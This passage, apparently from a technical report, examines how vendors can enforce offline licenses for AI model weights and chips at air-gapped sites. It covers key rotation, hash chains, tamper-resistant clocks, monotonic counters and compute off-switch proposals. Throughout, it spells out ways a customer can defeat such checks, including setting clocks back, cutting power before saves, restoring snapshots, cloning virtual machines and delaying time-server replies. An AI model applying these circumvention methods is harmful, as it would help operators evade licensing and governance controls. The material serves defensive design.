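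The vendor could avoid the large delivery by sending only K₂ and having a trusted program on site decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them with K₂. Either way, K still opens any saved copy of the old encrypted file, which contains the same weights as the new one.

| What the thief has | The vendor wraps the same key again | The vendor encrypts the same weights with a new key | The vendor encrypts a new model version with a new key |
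|---|---|---|---|
| Old content key and old encrypted file | Can run the model | Can run the model | Can run only the old version |
| Old content key, and later the newest encrypted file | Can run the model | Can't open the file | Can't open the file |

Encrypting the same weights again therefore helps only against someone who has the old key but no copy of the old file, such as an outsider who found the key in a leaked backup. A customer who keeps using a model after the license ends already has the old file, so the vendor would move a terabyte of data without stopping them.

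Re-keying mainly protects later versions of the model. If version 5 has its own content key, last year's key and license can't open it. The vendor has to deliver the new weights anyway, so using a new key for them adds almost no work. The value of this protection depends on how quickly the old version falls behind. A bank that uses a model to sort letters may be happy with the old one for years.

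### How long a key should serve

A widely used guide to managing keys from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a cryptoperiod as the time during which people are authorized to use a key. The final version dates from May 2020, and Barker and Barker (2025) released a draft revision for comment in December 2025.

The guide doesn't discuss model licenses, but it covers the same kinds of keys. The 2020 version recommends a maximum of one to three years for a private signing key, such as the one a vendor signs licenses with. The matching public key can stay in use for several years longer, so that old signatures can still be checked. The guide recommends no more than two years for a private key that unwraps other keys, like the one in the customer's machine. When that key is replaced, the machine could send its new public key out with an ordinary renewal request. A one-way site can't do that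 and would have to create the key elsewhere, as Broadcom's customers do. NIST also says that a key should serve only one purpose, so the machine needs one key pair for signing requests and another for unwrapping content keys.

The content key can last much longer. Under NIST's 2025 draft, a key for stored data may be used for decryption as long as the data needs to be available or confidential. Both versions justify long periods on the practical grounds that re-encrypting large amounts of stored data is a burden. A closed model's weights could therefore keep one content key for as long as that version of the model is worth protecting.

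NIST generally considers short key periods safer, because a thief has less time to obtain a key and gains less from it. But it makes an exception for keys that people deliver by hand. Each delivery is a chance to lose a drive or copy a file to the wrong place, so changing keys more often can increase the risk of exposure. NIST says it may be wiser to have "fewer, well-controlled manual key distributions". Air-gapped renewals are also delivered by hand, so this risk is an argument against monthly licenses, in addition to the cost of the courier.

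NIST's advice assumes that whoever holds the key wants to keep it secret and will stop using it when told to. That is true of a bank protecting its own records, but not of a customer who wants to keep running a model after the license ends. A cryptoperiod alone doesn't prevent that customer from continuing to use the key.

### Period keys from a hash chain

A vendor that ships a model update every month and gives each update its own key has to send the customer twelve keys a year. If one delivery goes missing at a one-way site, the vendor won't know to resend the key. A hash chain solves this by letting the customer calculate all the earlier keys from any later one.

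The chain works like the dated secrets that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. Its one-way step is a hash function H, which turns any input into a short output of fixed length. The vendor picks a random 32-byte key k(12) for December and computes the others in reverse:

k(i) = H(k(i+1))

So k(11) = H(k(12)), k(10) = H(k(11)), and so on down to k(1) for January. The vendor then releases the keys in calendar order.

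Suppose a site has received k(1), k(2) and k(3), but the drive with April's key gets lost. When k(5) arrives in May, the machine computes H(k(5)), which is k(4), and can open April's update as well as May's. It can also check that the new key is genuine by applying H once more, which should give k(3), a key it already has. It can't compute June's key, because that would mean reversing H.

The chain must run in reverse. If each new key were the hash of the previous one, k(i+1) = H(k(i)), a customer with January's key could calculate the whole year's keys on the first day. NIST's draft uses the term "key update" for schemes like this, in which a new key depends on the old one. It warns that someone who steals one key can work out all the later ones, and it bars US federal applications from using the method. With the reversed chain, a thief can work out the earlier keys but not the later ones.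 The reversed chain still doesn't meet NIST's definition of re-keying, which requires the new key to be entirely independent of the old.

A hash chain cannot enforce renewal for a model that stays the same. If k(1) unlocks the weights in January, the customer can keep the unlocked content key and ignore the rest of the chain. A later key also gives access to all earlier updates, so a customer who stops paying in April and comes back in September can open the updates for the months in between, as long as they have the encrypted files. The vendor has to charge for those months or accept the loss.

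A simpler way to survive a lost delivery is to put all the earlier keys in every license. After five years, the 60 separately wrapped monthly keys would take up only about 23 kilobytes. The keys can be independent of each other, and the vendor can leave out the months a customer didn't pay for. This is probably the better choice for license files on a portable drive. A hash chain makes more sense when space is very tight, for example when someone has to type the key in by hand.

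### How the US Army carries keys

Armies have to get new keys to radios and other equipment that can't always download them. A U.S. Army (2020) manual describes how an account manager loads keys into a portable device called a fill device, which users then carry to their equipment to load the keys. A designated officer, the controlling authority, sets how long each key lasts, decides when the next one replaces it and approves any extension.

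The manual requires a lot of supervision for these deliveries. Account managers must inventory the most strictly controlled material every six months, and outside auditors check each account every 24 months. An account that holds top-secret material needs a primary manager and three alternates, and no one may handle the material alone. The equipment is also expensive. Janes (2020) reported that the Army planned to buy up to 265,000 new fill devices for an estimated $850 million, or about $3,200 each.

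A vendor and its air-gapped customers could copy some of this. Named deputies would prevent a renewal from failing because one person is on leave, and an official who can approve extensions would give the customer someone to call when a delivery is late. The Army also keeps keys with units at the lowest level that can guard them, so that the units can replace a key quickly in an emergency. An AI vendor can't safely leave future licenses with a customer in the same way, because the customer might want to keep using the model without paying.

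Replacing a key also restricts a radio more than it restricts a model. Everyone on a radio network uses the same key, so once the others have switched to a new one, a radio with the old key can still decrypt recordings of old messages but can't take part in new conversations. A model can run without communicating with anyone, so an old content key and an old encrypted file work just as well after the vendor and every other customer have switched to new ones.

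## Telling the time offline and detecting a clock set back

A signed end date is useful only if the program checking it has the correct date. On an air-gapped network, the program has to get the date from equipment the customer runs, and an administrator can change that date with a single command. In August 2008, VMware customers set their servers' clocks back to get around a bug in the software's expiry check.

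### Where a computer gets the date

Inside a computer, a quartz crystal vibrates at a nearly constant rate and a counter adds up the vibrations. *SoK*, a survey of clock security (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), explains that the count begins when the machine powers up, so it shows how much time has passed but not the date. The operating system reads a starting date from a small battery-powered clock on the motherboard, then corrects it using a time server on the network.

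The customer controls the sources of time on an isolated site. An administrator can set the motherboard clock from the startup menu, and the time server is another of the customer's machines. Even if the server signs its answers, the customer holds the signing key. A virtual machine usually gets its time from the software that hosts it, and Davis warns in *Time as an Attack Surface* that such machines often accept this time without checking it.

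### Storing the latest time seen

License programs usually guard against a clock being set back by saving the latest time they have read, and they will not run if the clock shows an earlier one. *License time-guard*, the documentation of a small open-source project, describes a program that saves this time every minute and when it starts and stops.

Let s be the stored time, c the clock reading, g a tolerance for small corrections and E the end of the license. At each check, the program does the following:

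1. It refuses to run if c < s − g.
2. Otherwise, it replaces s with max(s, c) and saves it.
3. It runs the model only if s < E.

Suppose a license expires at 00:00 on January 1, 2028. The stored time is noon on December 20, 2027, the tolerance is 24 hours, and the program saves the time once an hour.

| What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|
| Sets the clock back to June 1 | The program refuses to run |
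| Stops the clock at noon on December 20 | The license never expires |
| Slows the clock to a tenth of its speed | The remaining 11.5 days last 115 days |
| Runs the model for 55 minutes, cuts the power before the next save and sets the clock back to noon | The stored time stays the same, so the operator can repeat this forever |
| Runs the model for 23 hours, then sets the clock back 23 hours | The change is within the tolerance, so the operator can repeat the same day forever |

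The rule therefore catches little besides a large jump backward. A better program reads the system clock only at startup and starts from the later of the stored time and the clock reading, max(s, c). It then uses the processor's counter to add the time that has passed since startup, so stopping or slowing the system clock during a run has no effect. Setting the clock back to repeat the same day also fails, because the program continues from the stored time.

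The program still can't count time while the machine is off. An office could use the model for 50 hours a week, switch the machine off the rest of the time and, before each start, set the clock back to the time of the last shutdown. The program would then count only 50 of every 168 hours, so a one-year license would last more than three years.

A power cut also erases any time the program has counted since its last save. Frequent saves mostly solve this for a large model. Reading 500 gigabytes of weights at 5 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, so if the program saves every minute, an operator who cuts the power before the first save never gets to use the model. But the stored time also has to be protected, because an administrator may be able to restore an older value from a backup.

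### How license managers apply the rule

Thales sells Sentinel LDK, a licensing toolkit that other companies build into their software. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a program that reads the system clock at startup and then keeps track of time itself. It stores the time on the computer's hard drive or inside a USB key. After a restart, it compares the system clock with the last time it stored, and if the clock is more than 24 hours behind, it blocks every application with a time-based license. Thales allows the 24 hours for software that people use across time zones. Within that allowance, a customer could repeat the same day if the program continued from the earlier clock reading instead of the stored time.

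Developers who use only Sentinel's programming interface have to be more careful because, according to Thales, the stored time updates only when the application logs in or out of the license or calls one of a few other functions. A model server that logged in once and ran for six months without doing any of these again could leave the stored time six months behind.

FlexNet, a licensing product from Revenera, can detect when the clock has been set back, but a developer may have to turn this check on. In *System clock rollback* (2009), a thread on Revenera's forum, a developer found that an expired license worked again after the clock was set back. A reply named the setting that enables detection.

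Other checks look for files dated later than the clock's current date. According to IBM, FlexLM, an older FlexNet product, examines the dates on certain operating system files. A file dated next March suggests that the clock once showed that date. *License time-guard* also compares the clock with the installation date of the program's own files. This is a weak check, because an administrator can edit file dates too.

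Some vendors don't tolerate even a small backward clock change. On devices covered by Zebra's *Time Tampering*, setting the date or time back by any amount causes a license error.

### What a signed date can prove

The vendor can provide a date that the customer can't alter. If the vendor signed a license on March 3, 2027, the current date must be March 3 or later. The program can store the signing date immediately, so a customer can't set up a fresh installation with the clock at 2020. Any other file with a signed date, such as a model update or a chip manufacturer's list of flawed processors, works the same way.

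But the signature doesn't show how much later than March 3 it is. As Nasrullah and Anwar point out, an attacker who intercepts a message containing the time can delay it for as long as they like, making the recipient's time wrong by the length of the delay. On an air-gapped site, the customer carries every message and so can delay any of them. A customer who has stopped renewing also doesn't need to bring in anything new, so the latest signed date on the machine may be the day the vendor issued the last license. For a one-year license, that is a year before the end date.

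To put an upper limit on the time, the machine needs something that keeps counting. Suppose it creates a renewal request with a new random number on Monday, the vendor signs the reply on Wednesday and an employee installs it on Friday. The reply contains the random number, so the vendor must have signed it after the machine made the request. The machine's counter shows that four days have passed since the request, so the signature is at most four days old. If t is the signed time and e is the time elapsed since the request, then

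t ≤ current time ≤ t + e.

The machine has now established that the time is between Wednesday and Sunday, and it can update both limits by adding the time it counts from then on. If the customer can stop the counter, the upper limit is no longer reliable, and the machine can establish only that Wednesday has passed.

### The clock in a TPM

The TPM, the security chip that can hold a machine's private key, also has a clock. The manual page for *tpm2_readclock*, the tpm2-tools command that reads it, lists two times in milliseconds. One is the time since the chip last powered on, and the other, called Clock, is the total time the chip has been on since someone last cleared it.

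The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for these chips, allows software with the right password to move Clock forward to match the real date. Nobody can move it back except by clearing the chip, which resets it to zero. Clearing also makes the owner's keys unusable, so if the vendor ties the content key to one of those keys, a customer who clears the chip to gain time loses access to the weights. The group's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists a revised version of the specification from March 2026.

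Like the hardware security modules that enforce a key's end date, a TPM can refuse to use a key once Clock passes a limit. However, Clock stops when the chip has no power. System software is supposed to move it forward at the next startup, but a customer who wants the license to last longer can skip this update.

A sudden power cut can even make Clock repeat earlier values. The chip saves Clock to permanent memory only from time to time, and the Trusted Computing Group's specification allows up to 2²² milliseconds, or about 70 minutes, between saves. The specification describes how an owner can exploit this to keep the saved time from advancing, by repeatedly turning the machine on, using the key and cutting the power before the next save.

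After an abrupt shutdown, the chip turns off a flag called Safe until the next save, to show that Clock may be repeating old values. A vendor could have the program wait until the flag is back on before loading the model. Each cycle would then move Clock forward by one full interval and leave the customer at most one interval of use, so the trick would gain nothing. But an honest customer might have to wait 70 minutes after every power failure. A chip that saves every four seconds, an interval the specification gives as an example, would avoid most of that wait.

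The vendor could instead limit the number of restarts, which the TPM also counts. If a license allowed 100 restarts and each one hid up to 70 minutes, the customer could gain at most 117 hours of use, or just under five days. The restart limit doesn't account for time that passes while the machine is off.

The owner can also change the speed of the clock. The specification allows an error of 15% and lets software correct for it. The Trusted Computing Group estimates that an attacker with the owner's password could slow the clock by up to 32.5%. At that speed, a one-year license would last almost 18 months.

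A TPM can be software rather than a separate chip. Trusted Firmware's *TPM 2.0 service* documents one that uses a software counter instead of a hardware clock. A vendor would therefore need to know which kind of TPM the customer's machine has before relying on its clock.

### Clocks with their own battery

The motherboard clock has a battery, so it keeps counting while the computer is off, but the customer can set it to any date. A secure clock needs a battery and protection against being set.

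Thales sells USB keys with a built-in clock, which it says give a vendor more control than the stored-time method. The clock keeps running when the customer unplugs the key or cuts the computer's power. To interfere with it, the customer would have to attack the device physically. Nasrullah and Anwar describe an attack that uses a laser to change the frequency of a quartz crystal, and Davis says temperature and voltage also affect such crystals.

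When the battery eventually runs out, the key stops working for time-based licenses. A vendor can set the key to fall back on the stored-time method so that the customer's software keeps running, but this also gives a dishonest customer a reason to let the battery die. The vendor has to choose in advance because, according to Thales, no one can turn off the fallback once the battery is empty. By contrast, the server from Elipse, which makes industrial control software, accepts a key with a dead clock battery only if the key has no expiration date, according to Elipse's *Protection Device*.

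### Satellite time

GPS and other navigation satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver doesn't have to send anything back. A site that lets no data out could therefore use a receiver if it can place an antenna with a view of the sky. After a power cut, the receiver gets the current time again once it picks up the satellites.

The customer controls the antenna, though. Nasrullah and Anwar note that someone with physical access can disconnect it and attach a cheap device that feeds a fake signal into the receiver. An attacker without access can record a genuine signal and replay it at higher power after a delay. If the satellites signed their signals, the customer couldn't invent a date but could still replay last year's recording. Satellite time can keep an honest site's clocks correct, but it does little to stop a customer who wants them to be wrong.

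### Protected counters in AMD and Intel processors

Processors have a timestamp counter that goes up at a fixed rate. On an ordinary server, the operating system can overwrite it, and the software that hosts virtual machines can shift it or change its apparent speed. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, two technologies for confidential virtual machines, prevent this interference.

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how Intel and AMD protect a virtual machine's timestamp counter. Intel doesn't allow changes to the counter from inside the virtual machine. If the host software shifts the counter while the virtual machine is paused, the processor detects the change and reports an error when the machine tries to resume. AMD's SecureTSC gives each virtual machine a steadily rising counter that the host and other virtual machines can't disturb. Researchers are still looking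 for weaknesses in both technologies.

The administrator can't slow such a counter, so a license program that starts with the correct date can keep good time for months, even if the administrator changes every other clock on the site. But the counter doesn't supply the date, so after a power cut the program has to start again from a stored time or from a clock outside the protected area. As with an ordinary counter, the customer can prevent the program from counting the hours when the machine was off, and might also be able to give it an older stored time.

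### Research on trusted time

Intel's older technology, SGX, isolates a single program in an enclave. This leaves less code to check than a whole virtual machine, but an enclave has no trusted clock of its own. Intel deprecated its function for reading a trusted time in 2020. Newer SGX processors let an enclave read the timestamp counter directly, but the operating system can still interrupt the enclave, and the counter may change before the enclave resumes.

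T3E, a system from 2023, uses the TPM as the enclave's clock. Because a reading can take hundreds of milliseconds, the enclave uses each one several times, up to a limit. If an attacker delays the next reading, the program reaches the limit and has to wait, and its users may notice the slowdown. Bettinger and colleagues point out that the right limit is hard to set because it depends on the program and the hardware. T3E also suits an air-gapped license poorly, because the users who would notice the delay work for the customer who is causing it.

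Another system from 2023, Triad, has a group of enclaves check the time with one another. When an interruption leaves an enclave's time uncertain, the enclave requests the time from the others and accepts it if it is later than its own. If none can respond, it requests the time from a remote server. Triad's designers didn't release their code, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne wrote their own version and attacked it in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025).

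Without an attack, the enclaves' clocks typically drifted by about 0.11 milliseconds per second, or roughly an hour a year, which a license vendor could easily tolerate. An enclave measures the speed of its counter by asking the time server to wait one second before answering. In the attack, the researchers delayed those answers by 100 milliseconds, so the enclave counted 1.1 seconds of ticks as one second. Its clock then lost 91 milliseconds every second. At that rate, a 365-day license would last about 401 days.

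The researchers could also make a clock run fast by delaying only the answers that the enclave had asked to receive immediately. The honest enclaves then copied the fast clock, so their own clocks jumped ahead. This attack would not help a customer extend a license, but a saboteur could use it to make licenses expire early.

TriHaRd, the same group's replacement for Triad, makes these attacks harder. Each enclave measures the counter's speed over a longer period, such as 100 seconds, so a short delay has less effect. It compares its time with the other enclaves' times but never copies them. In the group's tests, an enclave also had to check its time again after running for 1.5 seconds without an interruption, which prevented an attacker from isolating it for minutes.

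In tests without an attack, the clocks stayed within one millisecond of the correct time. When Bettinger and colleagues tried to slow one of three clocks without being detected, its error stayed within 130 microseconds. The attacked enclave's clock was available only 60% of the time, compared with 99.98% for those not under attack. Under a comparable attack, a Triad clock lost 93 milliseconds per second.

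TriHaRd is a big improvement, but it depends on a trustworthy time server and on attackers controlling fewer than half of the machines. A customer who keeps running a model after its license expires controls the time server and all the machines. To use TriHaRd for licensing, a vendor would have to install its own sealed clock at the site, with a battery and a signing key, and have the enclaves use it as their time server. The security would then depend mostly on that device. A small site could connect the device directly to the license program and skip the rest of the system.

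### False alarms and resets

Clock checks also lock out customers who haven't cheated. Suppose a technician setting up a server types 2037 instead of 2027, starts the model and then corrects the date. The program has already stored a time in 2037, so the correct date now looks like a clock set back ten years. Revenera's *clock windback detection with an flexnet embedded client* says that this kind of error lasts until real time catches up with the time recorded at the last licensing operation.

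A dead motherboard battery has the opposite effect. The computer may start with a date years in the past, and the program refuses to run. A connected computer usually corrects its clock from the network within moments, but an isolated one may stay wrong until someone notices. Thales and Revenera both say their software works again once the clock is correct.

Replacing a motherboard can also cause a false alarm. The new board's clock may be wrong, and if the TPM was on the old board, the new TPM has a different Clock value. A program that compares this value with the stored one could wrongly report tampering.

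Checks on file dates can wrongly report that a computer's clock was set back, even when it has always been right. Esri's *The System Clock has been set back to the past* (2020) warns that copying future-dated files onto the license server can trigger this error. The error doesn't affect customers with permanent licenses. Esri's *Error in debug log file* includes a log in which the license server shuts down in response, which could stop the software for everyone who depends on that server.

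The error messages can also mislead staff about the cause. Foundry's *How to resolve the "Clock setback detected" error message* lists "License not yet valid, may be valid in the future" as the message in earlier versions, and says the installation tool may report a corrupted license.

When correcting the clock isn't enough, the vendor has to reset the stored time. With Sentinel, the customer sends the vendor a file from the locked machine, and the vendor returns a file that updates the stored time. Thales' *Enabling Protected Applications Blocked Due to Time Tampering* tells customers to set the system clock correctly before applying a file that resets the stored time from that clock. FlexNet's method is safer for the vendor because, according to Revenera, the new signed response resets the stored time to the time of the response.

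A reset file moves the stored time back, so a customer could use one to cheat. The vendor should sign the file and tie it to the customer's request with a random number, as in a license renewal. A site that lets no data out can't send that request, so it would have to arrange the reset by phone or wait for the next license delivery.

Vendors could prevent some of these lockouts by not storing a large jump forward immediately. If the clock moves ahead by more than a month, the program could wait to store the new date until it has run for three days without anyone correcting it. A customer might gain up to three days from this delay, but a mistyped year would no longer lock the model for a decade.

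## Restored snapshots, copied machines and usage counters

A license program has to store the latest clock time it has read, or the number of hours the customer has used, so it can continue from there after a restart. The record is usually on a disk the customer controls. Even a customer who can't edit the record can replace it with an older copy.

### Restoring an old record

Suppose the bank in the sample license runs its model in a virtual machine, and an administrator saves a snapshot, a complete copy of the machine's disk, on January 2, 2027. The bank uses the model until December 30. The administrator then restores the snapshot and sets the clock back to January 2. The stored time matches the clock, so the program detects no problem. The license again has 364 days left, and the bank can repeat this every year.

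This is state rollback. Encrypting and signing the record doesn't prevent it, because the program wrote the old record itself and its signature is genuine.

Records of usage have the same weakness. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program in an SGX enclave that protects an account balance of 300. An attacker empties the account by sending 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restarts the program with the first record and sends 100 to a third person. The enclave keeps the operating system out of the program's memory, but the program depends on the operating system to supply the right record at startup.

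Software alone can't stop someone from restoring a program to an earlier state. Anyone who copies all of the program's files before the first run can put them back afterward, and the program then starts from exactly the same state. Cryptographers have designed "one-time programs" that can run only once, but these need special hardware, such as memory that destroys part of its contents when someone reads it. *Memoir*, a system by Parno, Lorch and colleagues for preventing state rollback, also assumes a small amount of storage that the attacker can't rewrite.

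### Running two copies under one license

A customer can also run the old and new copies at the same time. Suppose the bank buys 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). An administrator copies the virtual machine, including the license and the usage record, to a second server. Each copy starts with the full budget, so the bank gets 20,000 GPU-hours for the price of 10,000. If the license had an end date instead, the bank would get twice the capacity it paid for until that date.

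The copy fails on the second server if only a security chip in the first can unwrap the content key. But the bank can still run both copies on the first server, where they share the chip. With a dated license the bank gains little, because two copies on the same eight graphics processors can't do more work than one. With a usage license it still doubles its allowed usage, because each copy runs on four processors and counts only its own hours.

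If the virtual machine's TPM is software, a snapshot can include the TPM's stored data. *SvTPM* (2019) describes a virtual TPM that keeps its count of failed password attempts in a hardware counter, so restoring a snapshot doesn't reset the count. A vendor could protect a usage record in the same way.

### Tying a record to a counter

A monotonic counter is a hardware counter that can only go up and keeps its value when the power is off. Suppose the bank started with 10,000 GPU-hours and the counter at 0. The program deducts eight GPU-hours at a time, enough for one hour on eight processors, and raises the counter by one with each deduction. The counter is now at 99, and the bank has 9,208 GPU-hours left.

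1. The program signs a new record, "9,200 hours left, counter 100", and saves it next to the old one.
2. It raises the counter to 100.
3. It runs the model for an hour and returns to the first step.
4. After any restart, it accepts only a record whose number equals the counter.

If the administrator restores the first day's snapshot, the record shows "10,000 hours left, counter 0", but the hardware counter reads 100, so the program won't run. Changing the 0 to 100 in the record would invalidate the signature. Cutting the power mid-hour doesn't help the bank either, because the program has already deducted that hour.

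Like the date check, the comparison has to run in code that the administrator can't change, for example in a trusted execution environment. The administrator must also not be able to read the signing key, because they could use it to sign a false record.

One counter can protect many files. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the program computes a fingerprint of each file, combines the fingerprints into one, and signs the result together with the counter value. A license program could use a single counter to protect the latest time seen, the hours used and the random number for the next renewal.

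### Crashes, speed and wear

Parno and colleagues describe a simpler design that raises the counter before saving the new record. If the power fails between those two steps, the counter is at 100 but the newest record contains 99, and the program can never run again. With the order above, the same failure leaves the counter at 99 and the old record valid. The bank gains nothing from this, because the old record already includes the deduction for the last hour the model ran.

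This works because every deduction is the same. If a program handles varied requests, an attacker could crash it deliberately and try again with a different request. Parno and colleagues prevent this by keeping a short summary of all past requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program can only repeat the request it was already handling. This added 76 milliseconds to each request in their tests.

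Counters are also slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports that raising an SGX counter took 60 milliseconds on average. A simulated counter with that delay limited a test program to about 12 operations per second. A model server can produce thousands of tokens (pieces of text) per second, so a program that bills by the token would have to deduct tokens in large batches.

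Wear is a bigger problem for a license that lasts years, because the memory that stores a counter can be written only a limited number of times. The table combines figures from Parno and colleagues, Matetic and colleagues, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020).

| Hardware | Time per write | Writes before it wears out | Life at one write per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM memory (Parno and colleagues) | 34–82 ms | About 100,000 | 69 days |
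| TPM counter (*Trust Management as a Service*) | About 100 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 7 months to 2.7 years |
| SGX counter (Matetic and colleagues) | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | 2 years |

At one write per hour, even the 100,000-write memory would last more than 11 years. Hourly deductions are therefore practical, and an honest customer with eight processors loses at most eight GPU-hours in a crash. *CRISP* (2024) found that a counter built into a common type of flash storage was faster and lasted much longer than the other off-the-shelf counters it compared. *Ariadne* presents a method that flips only one bit of permanent memory per update and proves that this is the minimum.

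### Rollback and cloning in trusted execution environments

Most current trusted execution environments don't come with a counter. Early SGX processors had trusted counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not, according to Burke and colleagues. *Chimera* (2026) confirms that these environments still can't guarantee that a program resumes from its latest state. The vendor has to add a TPM, a hardware security module or a separate counter service.

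Matetic and colleagues found that removing the motherboard battery or reinstalling Intel's supporting software deleted all the SGX counters. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the counters worked again, which an air-gapped machine can't do.

The ROTE system has a group of machines store one another's counters. An update takes only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a fast local network, and if a single machine goes back to an old record, the others can detect it. But someone who resets the whole group can return it to its initial state. On an air-gapped site the customer owns every machine in the group, so ROTE is better at protecting the customer from one compromised machine than at protecting a vendor from the customer.

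Counters don't always stop copies. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by running several copies. Three of the 14 were exploitable even though they used a monotonic counter that prevented state rollback. SGX encrypts an enclave's stored data with a key that depends on the processor, so a copy on another machine can't read it. But all copies on the same machine have the same key, and only the machine's resources limit how many can run.

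Two copies could get around a careless counter check. Both start with the valid record "9,208 hours left, counter 99". The first copy deducts eight hours and raises the shared counter to 100. The second deducts the same eight hours, raises the counter to 101 and saves "9,200 hours left, counter 101". The bank has used 16 GPU-hours but paid for only eight. To prevent this, each copy should stop unless the new counter value is exactly one more than the number in its record. The second copy would then stop because the counter had gone from 99 to 101.

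The same group's *No Forking Way* (2023) introduced a way to detect copies without a counter or any outside help. The program, CloneBuster, fills chosen parts of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and times reading the data back. A second copy uses the same parts and pushes out the first copy's data, which slows the reads. Briongos and colleagues report an accuracy score of up to 0.99 out of 1, even with a demanding program running in the background. CloneBuster would suit an air-gapped site, but it was designed for SGX enclaves, and large models run mostly on graphics processors.

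All these defenses can lock out a customer who restores a backup after a disk failure, because the program can't determine why the restored record is old. Burke and colleagues built REBOUND, a system that lets authorized administrators return to an earlier version while keeping a tamper-evident log of who did it and why. They designed it for software releases, but a vendor could apply the same idea by letting the customer restore the model server and its settings but not the license record. If the failed disk held the only current record, the customer would still need a new license from the vendor.

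### Licensing by amount of use

A vendor can limit a license by use instead of by end date. The machine subtracts usage from a budget set in the license, and the model stops when the budget reaches zero. A budget of 10,000 GPU-hours lasts 1,250 hours on eight graphics processors. That is about 52 days of constant use, or 25 weeks for an office that runs the model 50 hours a week.

A program can count GPU-hours by measuring elapsed time, without checking the date, so setting the clock back has no effect. However, the vendor can no longer be certain that access will end by a particular day.

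| Situation | License with an end date | License with a usage budget |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sets the clock back | May last longer | No effect |
| A thief keeps the machine switched off for three years | Has expired, if the clock is right | The whole remaining budget is still there |
| Demand doubles in an emergency | No effect | Runs out in half the time |
| The customer restores an old record | Time already recorded is lost | Usage already recorded is lost |

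The third row is the main problem for a hospital or a military unit, which would use up its usage budget fastest when it most needed the model. A vendor could hand over a large reserve in advance, but a thief or a customer who no longer pays could use it too.

*Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes rules for governing AI agents, describes a signed license with both a usage budget and an expiry date, which hardware enforces without a network. The budget could count calculations, tokens, running time or uses of outside tools, and the agent stops when it reaches either limit.

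For a model license, a usage budget can limit use even if the clock is unreliable. Eight processors can use at most 8 × 8,760 = 70,080 GPU-hours in a year. If a one-year license includes a budget of 70,080 GPU-hours, an honest customer will never run out, and a customer who keeps setting the clock back can get no more than the equivalent of one year of constant use. An office that uses the processors only 50 hours a week could still make that budget last more than three years by setting the clock back, so the vendor might choose a smaller budget based on the customer's normal use.

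### Offline licensing of AI chips

The most detailed proposal for offline usage licenses applies to AI chips, not models. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes chips that work only while they have a license from a regulator. The aim is to make stolen or smuggled chips useless and to let governments halt dangerous training.

Each license contains a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the number of the chip it is for and its own serial number. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use them up in 7.7 days. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, does the following:

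1. It checks the regulator's signature and the chip number, and makes sure the serial number is higher than that of any license it has already used.
2. It permanently stores the new serial number and adds the allowed cycles to a meter.
3. It lowers the meter as the chip runs.
4. When the meter reaches zero, it halts the chip and looks for another license.

The meter's reading disappears when the chip loses power. The owner then loses whatever was left on the license, but an attacker has no saved reading to restore. The chip needs to store only one number per license in memory that can't be returned to an earlier state.

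Petrie suggests storing the license counter in eFuses, which a chip can burn but never repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, and each new license would burn one. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, the chip could accept a new license about every 18 days, and a power cut on the second day would waste the license's remaining 16 days. A chip without secure memory could instead generate a random number at every startup and request a license tied to that number. At an air-gapped site, someone would have to carry the request out and the license back after every restart.

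Owners could also stockpile licenses in case the regulator later stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that the chips have used their earlier licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding a secure clock so that unused licenses expire, but this again requires keeping time on a machine the owner controls, which is difficult.

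A later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would build the check into each chip's circuits by scattering thousands of small security blocks among them. Every block controls some essential function, starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on, and accepts only a license that matches its latest random number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Each license request would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, and Petrie notes that air-gapped data centers may worry that this data could carry secrets out.

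In 2024, Petrie estimated that existing chips could support the firmware version within a year, but that hasn't happened. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), offline licensing doesn't exist on current hardware, and manufacturers can't add it to chips that lack certain firmware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari classes hardware off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that enough chips would have the feature four years after that.

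The firmware version would also be easier to defeat. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, rate its resistance to tampering as low, although they favor the idea and point out that it can work on air-gapped sites. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licenses that unlock extra features on server processors. It shows that customers will accept chips with licensed functions, but a customer has much less reason to attack a lock on an optional feature than one on the whole chip.

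### What carries over to models

A chip license controls everything that runs on one chip, while a model license controls one set of weights. A thief could run a stolen model on any chip that doesn't require a license. AI vendors usually don't make the chips or write their firmware, so they can't add Petrie's design by themselves.

But a vendor can borrow the numbered licenses and the meter that resets to zero. It could divide 10,000 GPU-hours into 100 licenses of 100 GPU-hours each. On eight GPUs, each license would last 12.5 hours. The program would raise the counter once per license, or 100 times in all, and a power failure would waste at most 12.5 hours of use. This would work with an ordinary TPM, as long as the program that reads the licenses runs where the administrator can't change it.

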